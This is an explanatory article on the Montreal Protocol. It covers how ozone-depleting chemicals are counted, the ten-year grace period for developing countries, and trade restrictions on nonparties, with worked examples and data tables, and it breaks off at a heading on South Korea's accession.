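# The Montreal Protocol's grace periods, adjustments and trade measures against nonparties

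## The ozone treaty and how it counts chemicals

The Montreal Protocol is an international treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments agreed on it in Montreal in September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Every state has since joined. At first it required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and to stop increasing their use of halons. Later decisions turned these limits into bans and extended them to many more chemicals.

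Few treaties combine demanding obligations with universal membership. The Montreal Protocol does, and its negotiators included several provisions that might explain why. Scholars and diplomats still disagree about which of them mattered.

### Why the place of release does not matter

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most ozone lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Where the ozone thins, more of that radiation reaches the ground, raising the risk of skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

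CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Industry liked them because they react with almost nothing: they do not burn, and most of them are close to harmless to breathe. For the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Over several years the movement of the air carries them up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule:

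Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine can then repeat this cycle thousands of times before it forms a more stable compound. Bromine, which halons and methyl bromide carry upwards, works in a similar way and does more damage per atom. Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Protocol's administrative office, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there each winter and spring, and clouds that form in the cold amplify the destruction. The "ozone hole" is the region of very low ozone that results.

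CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, and CFC-12 about a hundred. Winds mix the air of the two hemispheres in only a year or two, so a tonne that escapes in Lagos does the same harm as a tonne that escapes in Chicago. No country can protect the ozone overhead by its own cuts alone, and every country benefits from cuts made anywhere, even if it makes none itself. If a factory closes in a country with limits and reopens in one without them (leakage), the damage to the ozone layer is no smaller.

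By the 1980s CFCs were in aerosol cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foams, and electronics makers cleaned circuit boards with them. Halons were used to put out fires where water would not work or would cause damage, such as in computer rooms and aircraft engines. Some of these uses have been hard to end. IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes delegates still discussing halon 1301 in civil aviation. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) also lists methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride, methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as ozone-destroying chemicals, with uses ranging from solvents to pesticides.

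### The convention, the protocol and its amendments

The Montreal Protocol operates under a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, and only parties to the Convention can join it. The UN's weather agency credits the Convention with recognising ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO, 2025). The Convention committed its parties to research and to "appropriate measures" but set no numerical limits. Two months later, British scientists published the first clear evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole. The Protocol then set numerical limits. Five amendments have since added chemicals or articles to the Protocol, and each binds only the parties that ratify it.

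| Instrument | Adopted | In force | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 1985 | 1988 | A framework for research and later protocols, without limits |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | Limits on five CFCs and three halons |
| London Amendment | 1990 | 1992 | Further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen Amendment | 1992 | 1994 | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide |
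| Montreal Amendment | 1997 | 1999 | Licences for imports and exports |
| Beijing Amendment | 1999 | 2002 | Bromochloromethane, and limits on HCFC production |
| Kigali Amendment | 2016 | 2019 | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone |

The 1987 text required developed countries to cut their CFC consumption in stages. Consumption was capped at its 1986 level from July 1989, at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, and at 50 per cent from July 1998. The text required only a freeze on halons at the 1986 level, from 1992. Similar limits applied to production, but manufacturers could make somewhat more to supply developing countries, whose deadlines came later.

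The current consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) still contains the CFC freeze, but not the 50 per cent cut, which the parties replaced with deeper cuts before it fell due. Between July 1991 and December 1992, a party's CFC consumption could reach 150 per cent of the 1986 level because the period lasted eighteen months instead of twelve. This kept the annual rate frozen while the parties moved to calendar years.

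Under Article 16, the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force. Otherwise, the Protocol would start ninety days after all these conditions were met. Without the two-thirds requirement, eleven small countries that used hardly any CFCs could have brought the Protocol into force. The requirement also gave early ratifiers some assurance that their own industries would not face limits while most of their competitors faced none.

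### ODP tonnes and the consumption formula

Some of the chemicals do far more harm than others, so the treaty weights each by its ozone-depleting potential, or ODP. This is the ozone that a tonne of the chemical destroys, divided by the ozone that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1, and Annex A gives CFC-12 the same value, CFC-113 a value of 0.8, and halon 1301 a value of 10. Multiplying tonnes by ODP gives ODP tonnes, the unit used for the original limits. Parties report unweighted tonnes of each chemical, which are then converted to ODP tonnes. The parties can revise the ODPs if the science changes.

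Each limit applies to the total for a group of chemicals. The five original CFCs form one group and the three halons another. A party may divide its allowance among the chemicals in a group as it likes, but it cannot offset excess halons by staying below its CFC limit.

The other piece is the definition of consumption. In Article 1 it has little to do with what consumers use:

consumption = production + imports − exports

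A country might, for example, make 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986, import nothing, and export 200 tonnes of the CFC-11 to another party.

- Production: (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 ODP tonnes
- Exports: 200 × 1.0 = 200 ODP tonnes
- Consumption: 1,400 + 0 − 200 = 1,200 ODP tonnes

A 50 per cent cut leaves this country with a production limit of 700 and a consumption limit of 600, before any extra allowance for supplying developing countries. It could give up CFC-113, make 700 tonnes of CFC-11 and export 100 of them. Or, if its electronics firms had no other solvent yet, it could keep making all 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 400, and make only 300 tonnes of CFC-11, exporting 100 of those. Both plans meet the two limits exactly. The treaty caps the total damage and lets the government, or the market, find the uses that are cheapest to give up.

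The protocol limits production and consumption separately because neither limit would be enough on its own. A producer bound only by a consumption limit could make unlimited CFCs for export. If only production were limited, countries that import all their CFCs would have no obligations and would depend on whatever the producing countries chose to sell them. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so consumption equals production, but only if every country is counted. This gives the parties a reason to care about which countries stay outside the treaty. From 1993, parties could no longer deduct exports to nonparties when calculating their consumption, which reinforces the ban on trade with nonparties.

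The protocol also lets one party transfer part of its production limit to another, as long as their combined total does not rise. The member states of the European Union can meet their consumption limits jointly.

The count excludes several things. Under Article 1, parties subtract chemicals they destroy by approved methods and do not treat recycled material as production. CFCs inside a finished refrigerator are not a "controlled substance", so trade in refrigerators does not enter the formula. Methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment is exempt. The treaty limits HFCs, whose ODP is zero, in carbon dioxide equivalents instead.

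The exclusion that now worries scientists most is for feedstock, a controlled chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another one. In principle, none is left to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced leaks into the air. They conclude that continuing emissions from industry are delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

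Finally, the formula measures what enters the economy in a given year, but the effect on the atmosphere depends on what leaks out. The CFC in a refrigerator counts in the year a factory makes it, and may not reach the air until someone scraps the refrigerator twenty years later. Governments accepted this gap because a small number of chemical plants made all the world's CFCs, and officials could check their output and the customs records but could not have metered every leaking air conditioner.

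### Depth and participation

The *depth* of a treaty is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. *Participation* is how much of the relevant group of states it binds, measured by their number or by their share of the harmful activity. Article 16 used both measures. It required eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

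Stricter treaties usually attract fewer members because no one can compel a state to join. A government that stays out of an ozone treaty pays nothing and still benefits from the ozone that other countries' cuts preserve. Deeper cuts raise both the members' costs and the free benefit to outsiders. Negotiators who need a reluctant government's signature are then tempted to weaken the requirements, for everyone or for that government alone, until it agrees. If they refuse, they may get a strict treaty with few members, and production may move to the countries that declined.

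Article 2(6) of the Protocol is a small example of such a bargain. It lets a developed country add to its 1986 production the output of plants that were under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987. National legislation had to have provided for the plants before 1987, they had to be complete by the end of 1990, and the country's consumption had to stay below 0.5 kilograms per person. These terms fitted the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. The other negotiators accepted slightly weaker limits in exchange for the participation of a large producer.

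Depth is also hard to measure, since nobody can observe what states would have done otherwise. A 50 per cent cut may be shallow if firms had already decided to switch. The Protocol's preamble notes that some countries had acted before 1987, and the United States had banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. That reduction was already in the American baseline, so the United States had to make the cuts agreed in 1987 mainly in cooling, foams and solvents. How much of this would have happened anyway is disputed, and the answer affects how much can be credited to any of the Protocol's provisions.

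The Montreal Protocol's grace period gives developing countries with low consumption more time to meet its limits, initially ten years. The Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay for, covers the agreed extra costs of compliance for these developing countries. The ban on trade with nonparties makes staying out more expensive by cutting a state off from the parties' supplies of controlled chemicals and from their markets. The adjustment procedure lets the parties tighten the limits on chemicals already on the list without a new round of ratification, so the limits can start out modest and become stricter once states have joined. Article 8 provides a non-compliance procedure for parties that miss their limits.

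### The ozone layer in 2026

WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. The executive summary of the newest edition is already public, and the core report will follow at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 edition, the last to appear in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 in the rest of the world. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates and adds that they depend on current policies remaining in place. It also reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

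The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres between early September and the end of October. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if levels of chlorine and bromine compounds in the air were still as high as in 2000.

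The Ozone Secretariat records that its head told the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026 that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. That figure presumably follows the Protocol's definition of production, which excludes feedstock. According to the ABC report in The Pulse of NH, the ozone hole will recover by the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment projected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

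## The ten-year grace period for developing countries

In 1986 most developing countries used very few CFCs. The negotiators worried that use would rise as these countries grew richer, because people buy refrigerators and air conditioners when they can afford them, and CFCs were cheap and easy to make. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites a contemporary estimate that India and China would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. A treaty without developing countries would eventually fail, but their governments were reluctant to give up a useful chemical to fix a problem caused by richer countries' emissions.

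Under Article 5, the compromise, developing countries that used little of the controlled substances would make the same percentage cuts as everyone else, but ten years later. According to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, the negotiators expected the delay to ease the cost of switching to more expensive substitutes. They also expected it to do little further harm to the ozone layer, since only countries with low use qualified.

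### Who qualifies and what they must do

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes both the original and current versions of the article. The 1987 version, in UNEP's *Article 5*, has three short paragraphs. The first contains all the numbers and works in four steps.

1. **Eligibility.** The party must be a developing country, a term the article does not define, and must consume less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person per year, weighted by ODP. It can qualify on the day the Protocol takes effect for it, or later if its consumption falls. The current text closes this window on 1 January 1999.
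2. **Ceiling.** During the delay the party may increase its consumption, but not beyond 0.3 kilograms per person.
3. **Baseline.** An Article 5 party measures its cuts not from 1986 but from its average consumption in 1995–97 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, "whichever is the lower".
4. **Delay.** The party meets each limit ten years after the date set for developed countries.

South Korea was close to the threshold in 1986, when it used 11,500 ODP tonnes, or about 0.28 kilograms per person. The OECD reports that South Korea lost its Article 5 status after joining, because its consumption had passed 0.3 kilograms per person, and regained it in 1994 after consumption fell.

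Under the 1987 text, Article 5 parties would have frozen their CFC consumption in July 1999, cut it by a fifth in 2003 and halved it in 2008. In London in 1990 the parties agreed on a full phase-out instead, with new dates for both groups:

| CFC consumption allowed, as a share of the baseline | Developed countries, as agreed in 1990 | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | July 1989 | July 1999 |
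| 50 per cent | 1995 | 2005 |
| 15 per cent | 1997 | 2007 |
| Zero | 2000 | 2010 |

Two years later the parties tightened the developed countries' limits again, to 25 per cent from 1994 and zero from 1996. A strict ten-year delay would then have moved the final date for Article 5 parties to 2006. But the London meeting had added a condition, still in UNEP's *Article 5*, that later changes would apply to these parties only after a review of their situation, due by 1995. After that review, the parties added a paragraph keeping the 1990 dates for Article 5 parties, which appears in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The gap between the two CFC bans therefore grew from ten years to fourteen.

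Suppose a developing country has a steady population of 50 million. It uses no halons and 10,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year, or 0.2 kilograms per person.

- Ceiling during the delay: 50 million × 0.3 kg = 15,000 tonnes
- Baseline: 10,000 tonnes, because the 1995–97 average is lower than 15,000
- Limit from July 1999: 10,000 tonnes
- Limit from 2005: 5,000 tonnes
- Limit from 2007: 1,500 tonnes
- Limit from 2010: zero

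The country could have raised its consumption by half before 1999 without breaking any rule. From July 1999 it could not exceed its 1995–97 average, even though that was well below 0.3 kilograms per person. A neighbour with the same population that had averaged 3,000 tonnes in 1995–97 would have been limited to that amount. The per-person ceiling was the same for all Article 5 parties, but the baseline set higher limits for countries that already used more.

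### A ceiling far above actual use

For the largest developing countries, the ceiling was so high that it hardly limited their consumption. China had about 1.1 billion people in the late 1980s, so a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person allowed it some 330,000 ODP tonnes a year. The OECD's table of CFC and halon use puts China's consumption in 1986 at 46,600 tonnes, about a seventh of that. The United States, the largest user, consumed 364,000 tonnes. India, with about 800 million people, used 2,390 tonnes, or three grams per person, and could have increased its consumption a hundredfold within the ceiling.

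Down To Earth's *The road ahead* gives world consumption in 1986 as 1,159,070 ODP tonnes. The Chinese and Indian ceilings together came to almost half of that. If both countries had used their full allowance, they would have offset most of the 50 per cent cut that developed countries accepted in 1987.

The negotiators could hardly have set the ceiling much below 0.3 kilograms per person without excluding countries such as South Korea. A lower ceiling would also have been hard to defend to people who did not yet own refrigerators, when Americans used about 1.5 kilograms each a year, five times the ceiling. China's consumption never came near the ceiling. The baseline and the dates limited China instead, but they had no effect until 1999.

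### Supplying the countries that could still use CFCs

Article 5 parties would still need a supply of CFCs during the grace period. As developed countries closed their plants, supplies would shrink and prices might rise, and a government whose refrigerator makers were running short might decide to build its own CFC factory. Because a new plant is built to run for decades, its owners would have good reason to fight later limits.

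The parties let developed countries exceed their own production limits to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. According to the OECD, the purpose was to secure supplies without encouraging new production plants. The OECD also mentions the fear that a few remaining producers would charge monopoly prices.

UNEP's *Article 2A* contains the current rules for CFCs. From 1994, for example, a country that had made 100,000 ODP tonnes in 1986 could make 25,000 tonnes under its ordinary limit and another 10,000 for Article 5 parties. From 1996 its ordinary limit was zero, but it could still make as much for Article 5 parties as it had made for them on average in 1995–97. That allowance then fell to 80 per cent in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. The last three steps match the cuts Article 5 parties had to make in their own consumption. A chemical company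 in Europe or North America could thus legally export newly made CFCs for fourteen years after the ban at home.

The shortage never came, and by 1997 the OECD thought the world had, if anything, too many CFCs. But the allowance did not stop production from growing in developing countries. DeSombre describes chemical companies from developed countries setting up joint ventures with firms in Article 5 parties to keep making ozone-depleting substances. She reports that by 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. The ban on trade with nonparties could not prevent this leakage because it occurred between parties.

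### Few developing countries joined before 1990

Under the protocol's terms, a developing country gave up almost nothing by joining in 1988 or 1989. It had no cuts to make for a decade or more and could keep buying CFCs from the parties. If it stayed out, it faced a trade ban. The parties were to stop importing CFCs and halons from nonparties in January 1990, and in 1993 they stopped exporting to them as well.

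Even so, the OECD found that very few developing countries besides Mexico joined the protocol until after the London meeting of June 1990. It concluded that the grace period was "clearly insufficient" to attract wide participation, even combined with the trade restrictions. According to DeSombre, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined by then.

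The ratification records make the grace period look slightly better. The Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Mexico ratified in March 1988, the Maldives in May 1989 and Malaysia in August 1989. The list in the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* adds Nigeria in October 1988 and Panama in March 1989, and UNEP lists Egypt in August 1988 and Ecuador in April 1990. Some of these countries' use of CFCs and halons was not negligible, and Malaysia used more in 1986 than India did. But China and India, whose future growth was widely worried about, stayed out.

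Article 5 let developing countries postpone the cost of switching to substitutes but provided no money to cover it. In the 1987 text, the parties promised to "facilitate" aid and access to technology, but they set no amounts or procedure. DeSombre thinks this vagueness is why the delay failed to persuade most developing countries.

The wording also gave developing countries little reason to join early. The deadlines were the same calendar dates for every Article 5 party, and a country could claim the delay whether it joined in 1988 or 1995. Apart from the trade ban, a government lost nothing by waiting to see whether the terms would improve. They did improve when the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, and China and India then joined.

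This record is weaker evidence against the grace period than it looks. Only eighteen months passed between the Protocol's entry into force and the London meeting, and many governments take longer than that to ratify a treaty. When the meeting opened, the ban on imports from nonparties was less than six months old and the ban on exports had not begun. The delay was not enough to bring in China and India, but nobody can know whether they would have joined for money alone, without the delay. DeSombre believes the treaty would have been politically impossible without different timetables for rich and poor countries.

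### Rising use and higher baselines

While developed countries made their cuts, consumption rose in much of the developing world. These are the OECD's figures for CFCs and halons, in ODP tonnes:

| Country | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |
| Philippines | 1,920 | 4,010 | +109% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| Indonesia | 1,710 | 2,880 | +69% |
| Thailand | 4,660 | 7,230 | +55% |
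| Malaysia | 3,840 | 4,760 | +24% |
| Mexico | 8,930 | 10,800 | +21% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| Argentina | 5,500 | 4,950 | −10% |
| Brazil | 11,300 | 7,780 | −31% |
| Venezuela | 4,590 | 3,130 | −32% |

Together these eleven countries added about 54,000 tonnes, with China accounting for more than four-fifths of the increase. Over the same period the United States, Japan and the European Community cut their combined consumption by about 783,000 tonnes, so the growth in the developing countries offset roughly 7 per cent of that cut. Some of this growth would have happened under any treaty the developing countries were willing to sign, since their economies were expanding and CFCs were still the standard refrigerant.

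The baseline rule may have made the growth worse. It based a country's later limits on its average consumption in 1995–97, which was still in the future when governments wrote the rule, so a country could raise its limits by using more CFCs during that period. The limit was the full average for five and a half years, half of it for two and 15 per cent of it for three, so each extra tonne in the average allowed about seven more tonnes between July 1999 and the end of 2009. Developed countries could not raise their limits this way, because their baseline year was already over when they signed.

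DeSombre points out that higher consumption in the 1990s also gave governments a stronger case when asking for money. In 1999 Malaysia said it would have to delay its planned CFC phase-out until more funding was available. The consumption figures cannot show how much of the growth was deliberate, because they would rise in the same way whether a government was inflating its baseline or people were buying their first refrigerators.

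### A market for old equipment

The two timetables also split the world market. Developed countries were moving to new refrigerants and machines while developing countries could keep the old ones, so manufacturers and second-hand dealers had an obvious place to send what they could no longer sell at home. A used refrigerator is cheap to buy, but it needs CFCs for as long as it runs. The CFCs inside it do not count as consumption under the treaty, so a country could import thousands of these machines without affecting its reported figures until it needed CFCs to refill them.

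At the parties' 1997 meeting, African governments proposed controls on exports of products containing CFCs. According to the OECD, they argued that importing these products prolonged their dependence on outdated technology and would cost them more later than it saved at first. The parties only recommended that governments regulate the trade.

The grace period did little to help some exporters in developing countries, because their foreign customers no longer wanted products that used CFCs. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, according to the OECD, while the Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports.

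Dumping continued after the CFC phaseout. *Preventing the Dumping of Inefficient Cooling Equipment Using Obsolete Refrigerants* (2024), a guide from the environmental advocacy group IGSD, covers the sale of inefficient machines with outdated refrigerants in vulnerable developing countries. In *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that grace periods were an advantage in the 1990s but now work against both developing countries and the climate.

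### Smuggling under cover of legal trade

Developed countries stopped making and importing new CFCs for their own ordinary uses in 1996, but millions of their machines still ran on them. DeSombre reports that nine out of ten American cars had air conditioning and that converting a unit to another refrigerant cost between $200 and $800. The United States had also taxed CFCs since 1990, and in 1995 the tax reached $5.35 a pound, several times its original rate. A garage that found untaxed CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make up to $2,000 on a canister.

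Smugglers could hide their goods among legal shipments because new CFCs were still legal in Article 5 parties, developed countries could still export them there, and recycled CFCs were outside the limits everywhere. If production had been illegal everywhere, any new CFCs would have been evidence of a crime. A smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled, since inspectors have trouble telling them apart. Another method was to declare that a cargo was only passing through an American port on its way to a country where it was legal, and then never send it on.

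Nobody had a reliable count of the illegal trade, but the OECD repeats an estimate of 20,000 tonnes a year, which would be about 7 per cent of the world consumption that Down To Earth gives for 1995. A federal prosecutor quoted in *HFC Smuggling* (Welch, 2017) said that importers of illegal CFCs got "a better return on their investment than cocaine".

Scholars disagree about how far the grace period was responsible for the black market in CFCs. Papasavva and Moomaw (1997), in *Adverse Implications of the Montreal Protocol Grace Period for Developing-Countries*, argue that the delay created a global black market, slowed the recovery of the ozone layer and raised the eventual cost of replacing CFCs. DeSombre accepts that staggered deadlines helped smugglers find supplies, but puts more weight on demand, which came from the taxes and the cost of converting old cars. Ending the grace period would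 not have cut off the smugglers' supply, because Russia, a developed country under the treaty, was another important source.

She also expected the smuggling to fade. Large industrial users avoided smuggled CFCs because they were often impure, and the cars that needed them were wearing out. She judged that the taxes, by speeding up the switch to substitutes, saved far more ozone than the smuggling destroyed. In 1997 the parties responded to the smuggling by requiring each party to license its imports and exports, which made it easier to compare countries' records.

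### Early phase-outs and a fixed end

Many Article 5 parties did not use all the time they had. By 1995, sixty of them had approved national programmes to end their use of ozone-depleting substances, and the OECD reports that 46 of these had committed to finishing before 2010. China promised to phase out CFCs and halons by 2005. Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela were already using less in 1994 than in 1986, five years before their first limit.

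Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, also find, using later data, that Article 5 countries on average began reducing their consumption before their schedules required it. The average may not reflect large users such as China, whose consumption almost doubled between 1986 and 1994, but it suggests that ten years was longer than many countries needed.

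Andersen and colleagues explain the early cuts mainly by cost. Replacing CFCs in aerosol cans saved money, and developing countries could copy methods that others had already tested. Multinational electronics companies required their foreign suppliers to certify that components were free of ozone-depleting substances, and some paid for their suppliers to switch. In 1987, however, industry expected substitutes to be expensive, and the grace period protected developing countries against costs that turned out to be small for many uses. The Multilateral Fund also paid for much of the work, so the early phase-outs do not show what these countries would have done on their own.

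Because the grace period had a fixed end, companies could plan for the phase-out. Someone thinking of building a CFC plant in India in 1992 could see that the home market would stop growing in 1999, halve by 2005 and close in 2010. Makers of refrigerators, which last for many years, also had to plan around the 2010 date. A permanent exemption would have been simpler to negotiate and would have looked much the same for the first ten years, but it would have allowed the plant's owner to run it until it wore out and then build another.

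The end date also meant that nobody had to persuade the Article 5 parties to accept limits once the grace period was over. They had agreed to the freeze years before it took effect for them on 1 July 1999. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, by contrast, limited greenhouse gas emissions only for developed countries and set no date on which limits for developing countries would begin.

Under the current Article 5, a party that cannot comply because it has received too little aid or technology may notify the Secretariat, and the non-compliance procedure stops while the parties decide what to do. Writing soon after the freeze began, DeSombre still considered it an open question whether the large developing countries would give up CFCs, and at what price. Lundberg and colleagues find that Article 5 parties stayed below their limits, on average, for most of the schedule. The best-known exception is the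 CFC-11 that factories in China made illegally after the 2010 ban.

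## South Korea and the ban on trade with nonparties

The grace period reduced the cost of joining the treaty for developing countries, and Article 4 made staying out more costly by restricting trade between parties and nonparties. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, calls these restrictions the main incentive to take part, and South Korea is the usual example. It had a growing CFC industry and expected to pay heavily for substitutes, but it also exported billions of dollars' worth of electronics, and the treaty threatened its access to its main markets. It joined in 1992. How much the trade restrictions influenced this decision depends on what they threatened.

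Article 4 covers the controlled chemicals, products that contain them, products made with them, and the technology and finance for producing the chemicals.

### The controlled chemicals

The 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave parties one year from the Protocol's entry into force to stop importing CFCs and halons from nonparties. A chemical company could therefore not move to a nonparty and ship its CFCs back. But the import ban posed little threat to a country that bought its CFCs abroad. Such a country depended on the parties' exports, which the 1987 text restricted less. From 1 January 1993, the text prohibited only Article 5 parties from exporting to nonparties. Developed countries could go on exporting, but could no longer deduct these exports from their consumption.

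Suppose a developed country has a consumption limit of 1,000 ODP tonnes, makes 1,100 and sells 100 of them to a nonparty.

- Until the end of 1992: 1,100 − 100 = 1,000 tonnes, which meets the limit
- From 1993: 1,100 tonnes, which exceeds it by 100

To keep its customer, the country would have to take 100 tonnes away from its own users. If the customer joined the Protocol, the country could deduct the exports again. The OECD explains the rule as a way to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join.

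Losing the deduction would have had little effect on Article 5 parties, which had no cuts to make for years and a ceiling far above what most of them used. This is presumably why the negotiators banned those parties' exports to nonparties outright. Without the ban, a company could have built a plant in an Article 5 party and supplied every country outside the treaty.

In London in 1990 the parties extended the export ban to all parties, keeping the 1993 date. From then on, a nonparty that relied on American or European CFCs would have no suppliers, whereas the 1987 text would have left it with reluctant ones. This was a large change, although Gallagher's description of Article 4 as "substantially unchanged" by the London meeting is fair for the import rules.

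The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, gives each later group of chemicals its own dates, some of which depend on when an amendment took effect:

| Chemicals | Ban on imports from nonparties | Ban on exports to nonparties |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons listed in 1987 | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| Hydrobromofluorocarbons | June 1995 | June 1995 |
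| Methyl bromide | Within a year of the Montreal Amendment taking effect in 1999 | The same |
| HCFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |

Listing a chemical did not automatically ban trade in it with nonparties. The parties listed HCFCs and methyl bromide in 1992, and a year later, in UNEP's *Decision V/20*, they were still asking for a study of whether a ban was feasible. They agreed to ban trade in methyl bromide in 1997 and in HCFCs in 1999. The HCFC ban started just over eleven years after the listing.

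### Products that contain the chemicals

A ban on the chemicals alone would have been easy to get around, because a nonparty could have put its CFCs into refrigerators and sold those to the parties. Article 4 therefore required the parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs or halons by the start of 1992, and then to stop importing them from nonparties. The list became Annex D of the Protocol. It has six categories:

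- air conditioners for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps for homes and businesses
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are partly finished ingredients for plastics

According to the OECD, the annex took effect in May 1992. The treaty gave parties up to a year from then to ban the imports, so the ban was due by May 1993. The summary box in the OECD's study dates the ban itself to May 1992, which confuses the two steps. The annex did not bind parties that formally objected to it.

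Customs officers could enforce this ban because they can recognise an air conditioner by sight. The European Community gave its officers a list of the products' customs codes.

The ban covered only imports, so parties could still sell refrigerators containing CFCs to nonparties. This gap was smaller than it seems because the CFCs in a refrigerator made by a party already counted towards that party's consumption, while those in a refrigerator made by a nonparty did not count towards any limit.

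The parties never drew up lists of products for the chemicals they added later. According to the OECD, this was because the parties were due to phase out the chemicals before a product ban could begin, and because the main producing countries had joined by then, so a ban would have done little for the ozone layer. The parties did not plan a list for methyl bromide. Farmers and shippers use it to fumigate soil, crops and ships' holds, and any traces left on food would be very hard to verify.

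### Products made with the chemicals

In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to make a wide range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food. Some of these goods, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, contained no CFCs when they left the factory. If the parties had banned imports of such goods from nonparties, a country outside the treaty could have lost a large part of its manufactured exports. The 1987 text instead gave the parties until the start of 1994 to decide whether such a ban was feasible and, if so, to list the products.

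The line between "containing" and "made with" was not always clear. Manufacturers used CFCs to blow bubbles into plastic foam and to cool plastics during production. Gallagher argues that if some of the CFC stays in the plastic, the product should fall under the stricter rule for goods containing controlled substances.

The parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, to look into the question. The panel reported in 1993 that testing could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense. Other products, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, contained no traces to detect. Since making each item used only a tiny amount of CFC, the panel concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer.

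The parties accepted this advice at their meeting in Bangkok that year. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they said a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to review the matter at regular intervals. The clause is still in the treaty, though the OECD thought it possible but unlikely that the parties would ever use it.

Instead of testing, governments could have asked factories for certificates, as some multinational electronics companies did with their suppliers. But while a company can visit or drop a supplier it doubts, customs services would have had to trust paperwork from countries with no treaty obligation to inspect their factories.

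### Technology and export credit

A nonparty cut off from imported CFCs could still build its own plant. Article 4 makes this only slightly harder. In 1987 the parties agreed to "discourage" exports of technology for producing and using the chemicals, and in the current text they undertake to do so "to the fullest practicable extent". Neither version prohibits a company from selling a CFC plant to a nonparty.

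The rule on public money is firmer. Parties must not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a nonparty produce controlled substances. Exporters of large industrial plants often depend on such support, so the rule could have stopped some sales, but the OECD mentions no such case. Both rules exempt equipment that recycles, contains or destroys the chemicals, and technology for developing substitutes.

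### Why South Korea joined

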